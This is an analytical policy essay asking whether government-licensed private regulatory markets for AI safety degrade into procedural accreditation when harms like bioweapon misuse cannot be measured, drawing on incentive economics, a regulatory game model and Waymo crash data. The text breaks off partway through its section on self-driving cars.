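# Do regulatory markets for AI become process accreditation when outcomes cannot be measured?

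## How regulatory markets are meant to work, and what the objection claims

A regulatory market is a proposed system in which companies must buy oversight from private regulators, which the government licenses and holds to results it sets. For example, the government would set a maximum crash rate for self-driving cars. Competing regulators would work out what car makers must do to stay below that rate, and every car maker would have to hire one of them. A regulator whose clients' cars crash too often could lose its licence.

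The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield described the general scheme in her 2017 book, *Rules for a Flat World*. Clark and Hadfield (2020) first applied it to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, which went online as a preprint in December 2019, when Jack Clark worked at OpenAI. Hadfield and Clark (2026) treated it at greater length in *Regulatory Markets*, published in the law journal *Jurimetrics*. By then Clark had co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that such a market would regulate. US legislators have also drafted related schemes, in which the private body is usually called an independent verification organization, or IVO. The law professor Gabriel Weil, a critic, lists versions in Congress, California and Connecticut in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026).

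Many of the harms that people most want AI regulation to prevent are hard to count, unlike car crashes, and a licence that depends on results is hard to administer when nobody can observe the results. The objection is that government will then license private regulators for having good procedures, as accreditation bodies already do for auditors in hundreds of trades, and that the claimed benefits of competition will disappear.

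### The model

Hadfield and Clark start from two deficits in AI regulation. The "technical deficit" is that legislatures and agencies cannot write detailed technical rules for AI nearly as fast as the technology develops. Governments have mostly responded by leaving the details to industry standards bodies, which creates a "democratic deficit" because private committees end up deciding how much risk the public should bear.

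Regulators had already tried two ways of writing fewer detailed rules. Performance-based regulation sets the result a company must reach and lets the company choose the method. Management-based regulation requires a company to assess its own risks, write a plan for them and follow the plan. A regulatory market is a variant of performance-based regulation that adds a third party. Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that somebody has to translate a target such as "fewer crashes than human drivers" into requirements for software, sensors and staff. The car maker does this under ordinary performance-based regulation, but in a regulatory market an independent firm does it, and the outcome target binds that firm directly.

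A regulatory market has three parties: the government, the companies it wants to regulate, and private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits. Companies must buy regulatory services from a private regulator, but they can choose which one and can switch. The regulator gets its authority partly from its contract with the company and partly from the government, which empowers it to impose requirements and collect fines. A company in good standing with a licensed regulator is in good standing with the state, and a company without a licensed regulator faces penalties.

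Private regulators are largely free to choose their methods. Hadfield and Clark imagine a regulator of self-driving cars that applies machine learning to data from its clients' vehicles to identify driving behaviour that raises the risk of accidents. In another of their examples, seven firms regulate facial recognition. Three inspect the systems' training data, three run statistical tests on the outputs, and one convenes jury-like panels to decide whether test cases show fair treatment. Hadfield and Clark think the public sector is unlikely to build such methods, and they hope investors will fund their invention as they now fund AI itself.

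Government would have a smaller task, because an agency would supervise five or ten private regulators instead of perhaps 1,000 AI companies in some field. The agency evaluates a private regulator's approach before granting it a licence, then keeps measuring results among that regulator's clients. It can suspend the licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it.

Regulatory markets are partly an old idea. American stockbrokers already answer to a private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules and expels members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. But Hadfield points out that this body has a monopoly and that the Commission does not hold it to outcomes. Regulatory markets would add competition and outcome targets, and the competition depends heavily on the targets.

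### Why the licence has to fix quality

A company that must hire a regulator, but can choose which one, has an obvious reason to choose a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark's answer, the central premise of their scheme, is that the licence already fixes the quality of regulation, meaning how far it achieves public goals. Private regulators compete instead on cost, efficiency and finding better methods.

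The car case shows how this is supposed to work. Say government permits a crash rate of *T* per million miles, and the clients of one private regulator together have *n* crashes over *m* million miles. The regulator keeps its licence as long as *n/m* stays at or below *T*. A car maker choosing between two regulators that both meet the target will compare fees, paperwork and delay. If one regulator finds a cheaper way of holding crashes below *T*, it wins business and the public still gets the level of safety it asked for. If another wins business by overlooking unsafe practices, its clients' crashes push *n/m* up, and it risks losing its licence and all its clients with it. The arrangement appeals to a government short of engineers because the agency can judge performance without understanding anybody's software or knowing the right way to make it safe.

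Suppose *T* is 2 crashes per million miles and a regulator's clients drive 10 million miles. If the regulator is on target, its clients should have about 20 crashes, give or take four or five by chance. If it is so lax that they crash at double the target rate, they should have about 40. An agency could tell the two regulators apart within a single reporting period. It would still have to account for differences between city streets and motorways, and for the chance that a regulator might sign up only the safest fleets. Hadfield and Clark accept that government would need techniques for working out how much a particular regulator contributed to an excess of accidents, but these are ordinary statistical problems.

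Outcomes are harder to measure when the harm is a terrorist using a chatbot to make a biological weapon than when it is a car crash. Hadfield's proposed outcome is that an AI model should not raise the risk of a non-state group developing such a weapon above the risk from existing tools and methods. This gives the agency almost nothing to count, though it is hard to fault as a statement of what the public wants. If the chance of an attack with a client's model is 1 in 100 each year under a lax private regulator and 1 in 1,000 under a strict one, then ten years without an attack are about 90 per cent likely under the lax regulator and 99 per cent likely under the strict one. Ten such years would barely help the agency distinguish the two, even though the risk is ten times as high under the lax regulator, and the observation that would help most is an attack. Hadfield and Clark would have an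 expert group judge licensees against a general principle, and do not claim that a numerical measure is available.

The premise also has conditions unrelated to measurement. A threat to revoke a regulator's licence is believable only if its clients can move to another regulator, so there must be several regulators, and each needs several clients. Hadfield and Clark concede that such a market will be hard to sustain where only two or three companies develop a given kind of AI. Government must also be willing to act. Hadfield says the integrity of the model depends entirely on government's capacity to regulate the private regulators effectively.

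### How ordinary accreditation works

Accreditation superficially resembles a regulatory market because it also places a private checker between an authority and a company. A company that wants an outside party to vouch for it hires a certification body, which audits the company against a published standard. An accreditation body, usually one per country, checks the certification body.

AI now has a chain of this kind. The bottom level is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. It requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Certifiers such as BSI, the British Standards Institution, are the middle level, and UKAS, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, is the top. UKAS granted BSI its first accreditation for certifying companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI has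 since added accreditation from the American and Dutch counterparts of UKAS (BSI, 2026). UKAS used another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which, according to its official abstract, covers the competence, consistency and impartiality of bodies that certify management systems (ISO/IEC, 2015). ISO/IEC 17065 does the same for bodies that certify products.

According to CEPA, a policy institute, Amazon's cloud division, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The certificates mean, it says, that an outside auditor has confirmed that the company has a process for identifying and managing AI risks, not that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026), Shea Brown, who writes for the AI audit firm BABL AI, argues that if a company had excellent governance documents but a hiring model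 that produced biased results, a management audit would miss the bias.

Hadfield and Clark make the same complaint about ISO/IEC 42001. Under that standard, they observe, a business sets its own objectives, such as "fairness", then assesses and documents itself against them, which leaves every technical question to the business. They call these controls important but say the controls do not reduce the technical deficit. This matters for the objection because a regulatory market that turned into process accreditation would become one of the things its inventors meant it to improve on.

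Even the original proposal did not separate regulatory markets very clearly from process accreditation. Clark and Hadfield looked for existing schemes that resembled theirs and found a promising one in the Medical Device Single Audit Program. Manufacturers choose and pay a private auditor, several countries accept its report, and officials audit the auditors, sometimes by attending an audit. Participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, with 14 auditing organisations to choose from. The programme had competition, a fee-paying market and public oversight of the auditors, but Clark and Hadfield acknowledged that it lacked a commitment to outcomes. Its standards concern quality management and may be highly prescriptive, so an unsympathetic reader could call it a well-run accreditation scheme.

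### What a licence can test

Hadfield and Clark use "outcome" to cover both metrics and principles, with examples ranging from accident rates to "maintaining public confidence in road safety". With so broad a meaning, almost any licence could count as outcome-based, and the objection would fail by definition. It is more useful to ask what evidence the licensing agency uses to decide whether a private regulator may continue operating. That evidence can concern harm in the world, the behaviour of AI systems in tests, or procedures.

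| Evidence behind the licence | Self-driving cars | Bioweapon misuse of a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in the world | Crashes per million miles among the private regulator's clients | Attacks or serious attempts in which a client's chatbot helped |
| Behaviour in tests | How the clients' driving software handles staged hazards | How often the clients' models give dangerous help to skilled testers |
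| Procedures | Whether the private regulator has qualified staff, independence and a sound method for reviewing incidents | Whether it has qualified testers, independence and a sound testing protocol |

A target is an outcome target in the full sense only if it is defined by actual harm in the world. A test result is a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for that harm, though it can be quite precise. Hadfield and Clark report that China's technical standard for generative AI requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. Passing does not establish that a model is safer in use. Hadfield notes that an auditor who tests a model only by sending it prompts from outside cannot tell how often real users send such prompts, and may struggle to establish whether the developer has altered the model since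 the test.

With cars, evidence from one row of the table can be used to correct another. If a private regulator has excellent procedures but its clients' cars keep crashing, the agency learns that the procedures do not work. If good performance on staged hazards fails to predict good performance on the road, someone can redesign the hazards. Bioweapons attacks are too infrequent to allow such corrections. An agency can see whether testers followed their protocol and how the model scored, but it has to rely on expert argument alone to judge how either relates to the chance of an attack.

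The objection is about how the agency assesses private regulators, so showing that private regulators will run technical tests on AI companies' models does not answer it. A private regulator might run inventive adversarial tests of its clients' models' behaviour, while the agency that licenses it examines only its staff list, sources of income and written methods. The companies would then undergo real technical testing, but the private regulator's licence would depend on procedure. Product certification already works this way, with a laboratory that tests the product and an accreditation body that assesses whether the laboratory is competent.

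### The objection, taken apart

Put as a single sentence, the objection sounds like one prediction. It contains three, and each could be true or false whatever happens to the others:

- (a) Where government cannot measure the outcome, the criteria for granting and keeping a licence become procedural.
- (b) Once the criteria are procedural, competition among private regulators rewards low prices and leniency.
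- (c) The resulting scheme is no better than ordinary accreditation.

No founding text sets out all three. Different people have argued for different pieces, often with another target in mind.

Experience in Europe supports the claim that audits drift toward procedure. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including their recommendation and moderation algorithms. Brown reports that most of the audit requirements were procedural, such as whether the platform had a risk process, documented its systems and followed its own policies. There were few criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved. Brown, who works in the audit trade, expects more work on criteria to fill this gap, so the finding is evidence about the current state of AI auditing and doesn't prove that it must stay procedural. That optimism seems fair for a hiring algorithm, because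 its decisions can be counted, but auditors of bioweapons risk would still have no harms to check their criteria against, however many criteria they added.

Advocates of IVOs also describe a scheme in which outcomes are the goal but the tests for licensing are mostly tests of plans. *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Freedman, says that government defines outcomes, and that IVOs then win licences by demonstrating "through their plans" that their methods are independent, credible and adequate. Government may revoke the licence if the plan proves misleading, if the IVO loses its independence or if technology makes its methods obsolete. The essay does not list poor results among clients as a ground for revocation. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVO legislation, and its own summary has IVOs determine whether a company has "taken the right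 measures" to meet the outcomes, which is a test of what the company did. These descriptions fall well short of an admission that licensing ignores outcomes, because a short essay and a web page need not list every ground for revocation, and a statute can add harm to the list.

The claim about leniency has the most defenders. In *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), its analysis of the state's unsuccessful SB 813, the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a "race to the bottom" among certifiers competing for business. Weil holds that verifiers whom developers choose and pay will tend to be lenient. Readers of the newsletter Hyperdimensional made the same point in comments to the policy writer Dean Ball, who had proposed a similar but voluntary scheme. Ball replied that a state could withdraw a lax regulator's licence, which would end legal protection for all its clients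 at once, and that this threat would make the regulator take major harms seriously. He also said that withdrawal would be very expensive for the state and that the harm would have to be quite bad to warrant it. His reply works best for harms that have already happened, but withdrawing a licence after a bioweapons attack would be too late.

Clark and Hadfield wrote in the first preprint that without strong oversight private regulators may "compete" only by lowering their standards. They drew this lesson from credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, an example that also shows why leniency and measurement should be treated separately. Bond defaults are easy to measure, but ratings were lenient anyway, and when Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission more power over the agencies in 2006, it barred the Commission from regulating the substance of ratings. Measurable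 outcomes therefore don't prevent leniency if government does not act on them. Procedural licences, in turn, need not produce leniency if, for example, government assigns auditors to companies, so that companies can't reward lenient auditors by choosing them.

Hardly anybody has argued the comparison with accreditation in the form given above. The nearest argument came from TechNet, a technology industry group that opposed SB 813 and urged California to build on established standards organisations instead of creating new bodies. Brown thinks the auditing profession's existing rules on independence, evidence and reporting already supply the framework AI assurance needs. Both argue that new institutions are unnecessary, not that a regulatory market would decay into accreditation. Brown also wants auditors to go well beyond management certificates and examine how AI systems behave.

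The comparison with accreditation is also the easiest of the three claims to get wrong, because procedural criteria alone do not settle it. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, and its certifiers cannot fine anyone. A regulatory market whose licences depended only on procedure could still compel every developer to submit to an outside regulator, give that regulator access to models and data, and let it impose requirements that no management standard contains. It is doubtful that regulators would use these powers much if developers could switch to a more lenient one. The scheme could also be worse than accreditation. Some of the American proposals give certified developers legal protection against lawsuits, which an ISO certificate does not provide by itself, and the California committee feared that developers with this protection would adopt a "check-the-box" approach and stop looking for new dangers.

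## Why theory says competition needs a measured result

Most of the theory behind the objection is older than modern AI. It covers meat plants, warehouses, schools and prisons, but all of it is about how to control somebody's work without being able to see what that work achieves.

### Why a licensing agency falls back on procedures

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, asked when a government should tell firms how to plan (management-based rules) instead of what result to reach (performance-based rules). They also considered technology-based rules, which prescribe equipment or working methods.

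The choice of rule depends mainly on how easily government can measure results and how much firms and their technology vary. A performance-based rule is workable if government can cheaply measure the result or something closely correlated with it. If firms resemble one another and their technology changes slowly, government can find out what works and prescribe it. Where results are hard to measure and firms differ, both options fail, and Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management-based rules.

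Meat inspection shows how this happens. American inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. Laboratory tests do, but they can cover only a limited number of samples, and some meat has to leave the plant before the results arrive. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore required meat and poultry processors to identify the points in their process where they could control contamination, set a limit for each point, monitor it and keep records. The Department no longer had to know the best way to run every plant, but its inspectors had to judge whether each plant's plan was adequate. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report from Congress's auditors that found inspectors typically lacked the expertise to do this.

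In a regulatory market, the private regulators are the firms that the licensing agency regulates. They differ by design, because the scheme is partly meant to let them try different methods. Prescribing a method would defeat that purpose, so the agency is left to regulate by results. If it cannot measure results, it can still demand a sound plan, qualified staff and records showing that the regulator followed its plan. This would be management-based regulation of regulators, which is hard to distinguish from process accreditation. Coglianese and Lazer did not consider this case, but their reasoning extends to it easily and gives good support to the claim that licensing criteria become procedural.

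A plan is useful evidence only if somebody knows that following it leads to the result. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, by the management scholar William Ouchi (1979), treats this knowledge as a separate condition from being able to measure the result. In Ouchi's account, a manager can either watch what people do or measure what they produce. Watching is enough in a tin-can factory, because engineers know which steps guarantee the right cans. In a fashion boutique, nobody can write down the rules of good buying, but a manager can judge buyers by their sales and markdowns. Neither method works in a company's research laboratory, because no set of rules produces discoveries and people may take fifty years to appreciate one. Ouchi argued that such organisations rely on shared values and ritual, recruiting people whose long training has taught them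 what to care about and keeping up ceremonies such as seminars and publishing.

Testing a chatbot for bioweapons risk most resembles the work of the research laboratory. Attacks are too rare to provide a measured result, and no known set of tests, even when carried out correctly, guarantees that a model cannot help an attacker. An agency therefore learns much less from checking that testers followed their protocol than a foreman does from checking work in the can factory. If Ouchi is right, the agency will look to the testers' training, professional standing and commitment. Accreditation bodies already examine competence and impartiality.

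Ouchi saw some value in this kind of control and asked what alternative there was. But he warned that it works poorly when there is turnover or when people have mixed backgrounds. Hadfield and Clark want regulatory markets to attract start-ups, venture capital and unfamiliar methods, which would weaken the shared norms the agency would have to rely on.

Another of Ouchi's examples, the Apollo moon missions, complicates the objection. Their results were easy to measure, since the capsule either came back or did not, but mission controllers still monitored every step because even one failure would have done too much harm. Likewise, even if bioweapons attacks were common enough to count, a government would hardly want to use the count to decide which AI testers to license. Checking procedures can be the right choice for catastrophic harms, but Apollo's controllers could specify every step that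 a successful mission required, and AI testers cannot yet do the equivalent.

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson used the term "procedural organisations" for agencies whose managers can see what their staff do but not what it achieves. His examples include peacetime armies, which cannot observe whether they would win a war and so manage themselves by drill and standard procedure. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan had gone further in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), arguing that organisations such as schools win acceptance by adopting the formal structures that outsiders expect, then keep those structures only loosely connected to the daily work. A private regulator could likewise have an excellent testing manual that has little to do with how its staff treat an important client, and an agency could not detect this by inspecting the manual.

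### What competition rewards when nobody can see quality

Procedural licensing would not by itself make competition harmful, because private regulators might do excellent work out of conviction even if the agency looked only at their manuals. But the economics of incentives explains why competition would make that conviction harder to sustain.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, started from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill pupils for the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled a worker who divides attention between a measurable task and an unmeasurable one. The worker receives a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of the measured task. If the worker does none of the unmeasured task, the employer gets nothing of value. The worker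 is content to work up to a certain amount but dislikes working more.

If α is zero, the worker puts in the comfortable amount of work and has no reason not to divide it as the employer asks. If α is above zero, only time on the measured task earns extra pay, so the worker abandons the unmeasured task and the employer loses everything. The best bonus is therefore zero. This holds even for a worker who does not mind financial risk, although aversion to risk is the usual reason in economics for keeping bonuses small.

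A private regulator's clients can easily measure its fees, delays and paperwork, but nobody can easily measure how hard it looks for dangerous capabilities. Competition for clients acts like a positive α, rewarding the regulator for what clients can measure. An employer can avoid this problem by paying a flat salary, but a government that has created a competitive market has given up that option. The incentives are also worse than in the school, because a developer in a hurry may well want less scrutiny, whereas few parents want their children to be less curious.

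The result depends on the two tasks competing for attention. In the more general version of the model, the best bonus for the measured task rises and falls with

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂),

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of a little more of the measured and unmeasured tasks. *C*₁₂ is positive if more work on one task makes the other more costly to do, and negative if it makes the other cheaper. (*C*₂₂, which is positive, is the rate at which the unmeasured task becomes harder as the worker does more of it.) When *C*₁₂ is negative, the bonus should go up. A private regulator that automated its adversarial tests might become both cheaper and more thorough, and then price competition would improve safety. Hadfield and Clark are betting on inventions of this kind. The bet is reasonable, but a regulator can also save money by testing less, which requires no invention at all.

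In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny studied the same temptation in private prisons. A government can specify much of what it wants from a prison, but it cannot foresee everything that affects safety, so a contractor may be able to hire cheaper guards without breaking the contract. In their model, effort *e* spent on cutting costs saves *c*(*e*) and reduces quality by *b*(*e*). Society would want the contractor to stop when the next unit of effort saves just enough to cover both the effort and the lost quality, which is where *c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1. The contractor keeps the savings but does not bear the loss of quality, so it continues until *c*′(*e*) = 1. Because each further unit of effort saves less than the one before, the contractor cuts too far.

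The model is not a general argument against private provision. A contractor also has a stronger motive than a public employee to find improvements, because it can bargain for a higher price in return. Quality may therefore be better or worse than in a public prison, though the service is generally cheaper. Hart and colleagues also say that competition between contractors typically strengthens the case for privatisation, which seems to weaken the objection.

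But the customer in Hart and colleagues' model is the government, which wants quality and can observe it but cannot prove to a court what it has observed. In a regulatory market, the customer is the AI developer, and competition makes suppliers attentive to whoever chooses them. Hart and colleagues also assume that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the savings. That may be reasonable for many public services, but a private regulator that saved a few thousand dollars on testers' time could miss a flaw that helps somebody start an epidemic.

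### What it takes to keep a private regulator strict

Strong incentives can work well if the person who has them also owns something that neglect would damage. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of fast-food chains, managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees running nearly identical restaurants pay at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties, so they have a strong incentive to sell more, but they also own the long-term value of the business and lose money if they let it decline. A licence could discipline a private regulator in the same way if neglecting safety put the licence at risk.

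A simple condition shows how much risk is necessary. Let *V* be the value of the licence to the regulator, *g* the extra profit it can make in a year by being lenient, and *p* the amount by which leniency raises its chance of losing the licence that year. A regulator that cares only about money will stay strict if

*p* × *V* ≥ *g*.

If the licence is worth $50 million and leniency brings in $4 million a year, *p* must be at least 8 per cent. At 5 per cent, a lenient regulator would expect to lose $2.5 million and gain $4 million.

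Competition tends to make the condition harder to meet. A licence's value comes from the profits its owner expects to make, and price competition reduces those profits. If it brought *V* down to $20 million, *p* would have to reach 20 per cent. Competition can also increase *g*, because there are more clients to win from rivals. Government could make each licence more valuable by issuing fewer, but this would reduce the competition it set up the market to create.

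The value of *p* depends on what the agency can observe. Laxity shows up quickly in crash figures, so for self-driving cars *p* depends mainly on whether the agency is willing to act. For bioweapons, the odds of an attack given earlier were 1 in 100 a year under a lax regulator and 1 in 1,000 under a strict one. Even if government revoked the licence after every attack, *p* would be only 0.9 per cent, and the licence would have to be worth about $444 million to outweigh a $4 million gain from leniency.

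Checking paperwork may not help, because *p* is a lenient regulator's chance of losing its licence minus a strict regulator's chance. Suppose an agency inspects every regulator's records once a year and finds grounds for revocation in 3 per cent of cases. If lenient regulators fail no more often than strict ones, *p* is zero. More frequent inspections would then burden both without making leniency less profitable.

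A private regulator can be lenient and still keep complete, truthful records. Its testers can stop after two days when a third would have exposed a flaw, or accept a developer's assurance that a problem has been fixed. Its managers can assign people who have suitable qualifications but no talent for breaking models. Skipping the tests altogether would be easier to detect, because the regulator would have to invent results and a good auditor might notice.

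Coglianese and Lazer reached a similar result for ordinary firms. In their model, firms face one expected penalty for failing to plan and another for failing to carry out the plan. If government can enforce only the planning, firms will carry out only the plans that suit them. Massachusetts, for example, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to make any. In one survey, about 80 per cent of the facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. The law relies on the money that firms often save by using fewer chemicals. Planning rules alone are less likely to produce strict testing, because a private regulator pays for the testing and may also lose the client.

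Coglianese and Lazer also found a tension in how precisely government should write such rules. If a rule requires only "appropriate" procedures, inspectors have little basis for objecting, and firms that have won over their inspectors can exploit the ambiguity. But firms lose the freedom to find better methods when a rule spells out everything. A licensing agency would face the same choice, and it would be harder because better methods are the main thing the agency hopes to get from the market.

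The condition leaves out professional pride, lawsuits and reputation, any of which might keep a regulator strict when *p* is low. It also treats *g* as given, although how much real inspectors gain from leniency is an empirical question. Government could raise *p* by testing some models itself, but it would then need some of the expertise it had hoped to buy.

### Paying regulators for what they catch, or for what they do not miss

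*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulatory market as a game between 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good testing, which costs one unit more than careless testing. In the main simulations, a regulator that invests has a 60 per cent chance of catching an unsafe company, and one that doesn't has no chance.

The companies see what kind of regulator they face and then race one another to develop a new AI capability. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but may lead to disaster. A regulator that catches an unsafe company makes it slow down to half the speed of a safe one. Companies can choose to be safe always, never, or only when their regulator is careful. Over time, players who do badly tend to copy players who do better.

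Without a regulator, companies sometimes choose not to be safe even when society would be better off if they were. Bova and colleagues asked how government could persuade private regulators to be careful in such cases. A flat payment for every client does not work, because careful and careless regulators both collect it. A licence that any regulator can keep by having good paperwork has the same problem.

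They then compared two other schemes. A "bounty incentive" pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant incentive" pays every regulator, but government takes the money back if it discovers unsafe behaviour that the regulator missed. With a payment of 1.2 units, the regulators' payoffs are as follows.

| What companies do | Bounty: careful regulator | Bounty: careless regulator | Vigilant: careful regulator | Vigilant: careless regulator |
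|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never act safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Act safely only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row is the most important because it describes companies that adjust to the regulator they face. Under the bounty, a careful regulator deters its clients from wrongdoing, so it catches nobody and loses the money it invested. A careless regulator also catches nobody, but has spent nothing. In the simulations, regulators stopped investing and companies behaved as they would have without any regulatory market. The bounty pays regulators for catching wrongdoing rather than for the result government wants, which is that no wrongdoing occurs.

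Under the vigilant incentive, a careful regulator keeps its payment and comes out 0.2 ahead, while a careless one has to return the money. Many regulators therefore invested, and companies behaved more safely. Some regulators still became careless because, as the top row shows, once companies act safely under either kind of regulator, a careless regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2. When regulators become careless, unsafe behaviour can return.

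The calculation assumes that government discovers everything the regulators miss. Suppose instead that it discovers a fraction *q* of the lapses, and call the payment *R*. When companies adjust to their regulator, a careless regulator can expect to keep (1 − *q*)*R*, while a careful one gets *R* − 1. The careful regulator earns more only if *qR* is greater than 1. At a payment of 1.2, government would have to find more than five lapses in every six. If it found one in ten, the payment would have to exceed 10 units, or ten times the cost of being careful.

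This is the same condition as before, except that the government payment replaces the licence and the cost of good testing replaces the gain from leniency. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme needs a government that understands advanced AI and can monitor companies independently. They suggest estimating how often regulators detect unsafe behaviour from the reliability of audits in related fields, but worry that the answer might come too late to change course.

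The model favours regulatory markets in one respect, because it assigns companies to regulators and so prevents them from seeking out a lenient one. Bova and colleagues expect that, if the market set prices, companies would probably pay more for a regulator they thought would judge them favourably. They also see a reason for hope, because some companies might pay more for a prestigious regulator to win their users' trust. If enough did so, *g* would disappear and strictness would be profitable.

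The model also contains an argument for regulatory markets. Bova and colleagues compared the market with a government regulator that was equally good at detecting unsafe behaviour. The government regulator deterred all the unsafe behaviour that society would want to deter, but it also punished companies when the risk was low and society would have gained from faster development. In such cases, private regulators under the vigilant incentive mostly stopped investing, so they did less damage. This could be a substantial advantage for a government unsure how dangerous a technology is, though it too relies on the government discovering what private regulators miss.

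### Whether experts can judge an outcome without measuring it

So far, we have treated an outcome as something an agency can count. Hadfield and Clark also accept principles as outcomes, with experts judging who satisfies them. Their most detailed example concerns bioweapons.

In the example, the government announces that developers of the most advanced AI models will have to hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. It then sets up an expert group to license these companies based on whether their work "warrants high confidence" that skilled attackers could not use a model to make a biological weapon more easily. The experts decide what counts as high confidence and which methods of attack are the state of the art. They first judge applicants on the material they submit, then re-examine licensees' systems, technology and performance, perhaps often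 at the beginning. They may later add further requirements or numerical measures. Hadfield and Clark say the essence of this oversight is its focus on outcomes.

The principle describes an outcome, but the experts seem likely to judge it mostly by the method and quality of the search. Whether a red-teaming company's work justifies confidence in a model depends on how skilled its testers are, how hard they tried and whether they used current techniques. An expert group assessing these things would have a far more demanding job than someone checking a quality manual, but it would not observe whether the risk of an attack had fallen.

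The same thing happens in Hadfield and Clark's example of seven private regulators of facial recognition. Country A licenses all seven. Country B turns down the one that convenes jury-like panels, because it lacks confidence in a qualitative approach. Country C turns down the three that inspect training data, because it doubts that controlling the data in advance is enough. Hadfield and Clark say each country is assessing whether regulators meet its goals for demographic outcomes. But B and C reject entire techniques, and Hadfield and Clark mention no poor results among the clients of the rejected regulators.

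With facial recognition, however, such judgments can be corrected. A company operating under the jury-based regulator in Country A produces data on how its system treats different groups. Hadfield and Clark point out that Country B could learn from this data that the jury method meets its goals after all. Confidence in a technique then substitutes for results only provisionally. The bioweapons experts would have no comparable way to learn that they had licensed the wrong company, except after a disaster.

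Even with expert judgment, licensing for bioweapons testing would rest on methods, as the objection predicts. But the claim that competition will then reward leniency assumes that the agency cannot tell a strict regulator from a lenient one, and good experts might be able to. If they read the full transcripts of tests, questioned the testers and tried the attacks that a licensee had left out, a lenient regulator would run a real risk of exposure. Experts can therefore raise *p* in the earlier condition without measuring any harm, but only if they see the work itself and have time to study it. A group that relied on applicants' submissions would again be judging paperwork.

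The experts would also have to be independent in a very small field. Hadfield and Clark mention METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as the kind of organisation that might seek a licence. METR grew out of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano. He and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had both worked at OpenAI, and he later led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. None of this suggests misconduct, and people who have built AI systems are often the best at testing them. Ouchi would probably have seen these ties as a promising basis for shared norms. But the testers, the staff of the companies they test and the officials who judge the testers would often be former colleagues.

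Hadfield and Clark list the usual causes of regulatory capture, such as lobbying, overlapping professional networks and industry control of the information that regulators need. They add that a regulatory market creates a further risk, because private regulators competing for customers may help AI companies cheat. Their remedy is for government to monitor results and credibly threaten the regulators' licences, which assumes that the results can be measured.

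They also argue that private regulators have a reason to expose rivals who win business by cheating. This could work even for bioweapons risk if a model is open to the public. A regulator that lost a client to a more lenient competitor could test the client's model and show the agency what the competitor had missed. Rivals would then supply some of the vigilance that Bova and colleagues require of government. This check would not work for models that a developer uses only internally, and a regulator that often embarrassed AI companies might struggle to attract new clients. Hadfield and Clark also recognise that private regulators might collude.

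All these safeguards need a market with enough participants, and Hadfield and Clark doubt that two or three developers would be enough. Suppose three developers share two private regulators. Revoking one regulator's licence would create a monopoly, so government will hesitate to do it, and *p* will be low however good the evidence is. A regulator with two clients may lose half its income if one leaves, so it has a strong incentive to keep both happy.

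Hadfield and Clark suggest limits on market share and rules that make switching easier. They also expect a worldwide market to support more regulators than a national one. That may well be true of facial recognition, but few companies anywhere build the most advanced models, so a worldwide market would add far fewer clients for a regulator of those models.

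## Which AI outcomes can be measured today

Governments can mostly measure the results they care about for self-driving cars and can partly measure them for the everyday behaviour of chatbots, but they largely cannot for catastrophic misuse or for AI systems that escape human control. The objection to regulatory markets assumes that governments cannot measure these results, so it is strongest in the last two cases.

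### Self-driving cars

According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is the only major operator that voluntarily reports how far its cars travel without a human driver. Most of the evidence on crash rates is therefore about Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo itself, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* lists reductions of 96 per cent for crashes at intersections, 92 per cent for crashes with pedestrians and 85 per cent for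 suspected serious injuries.

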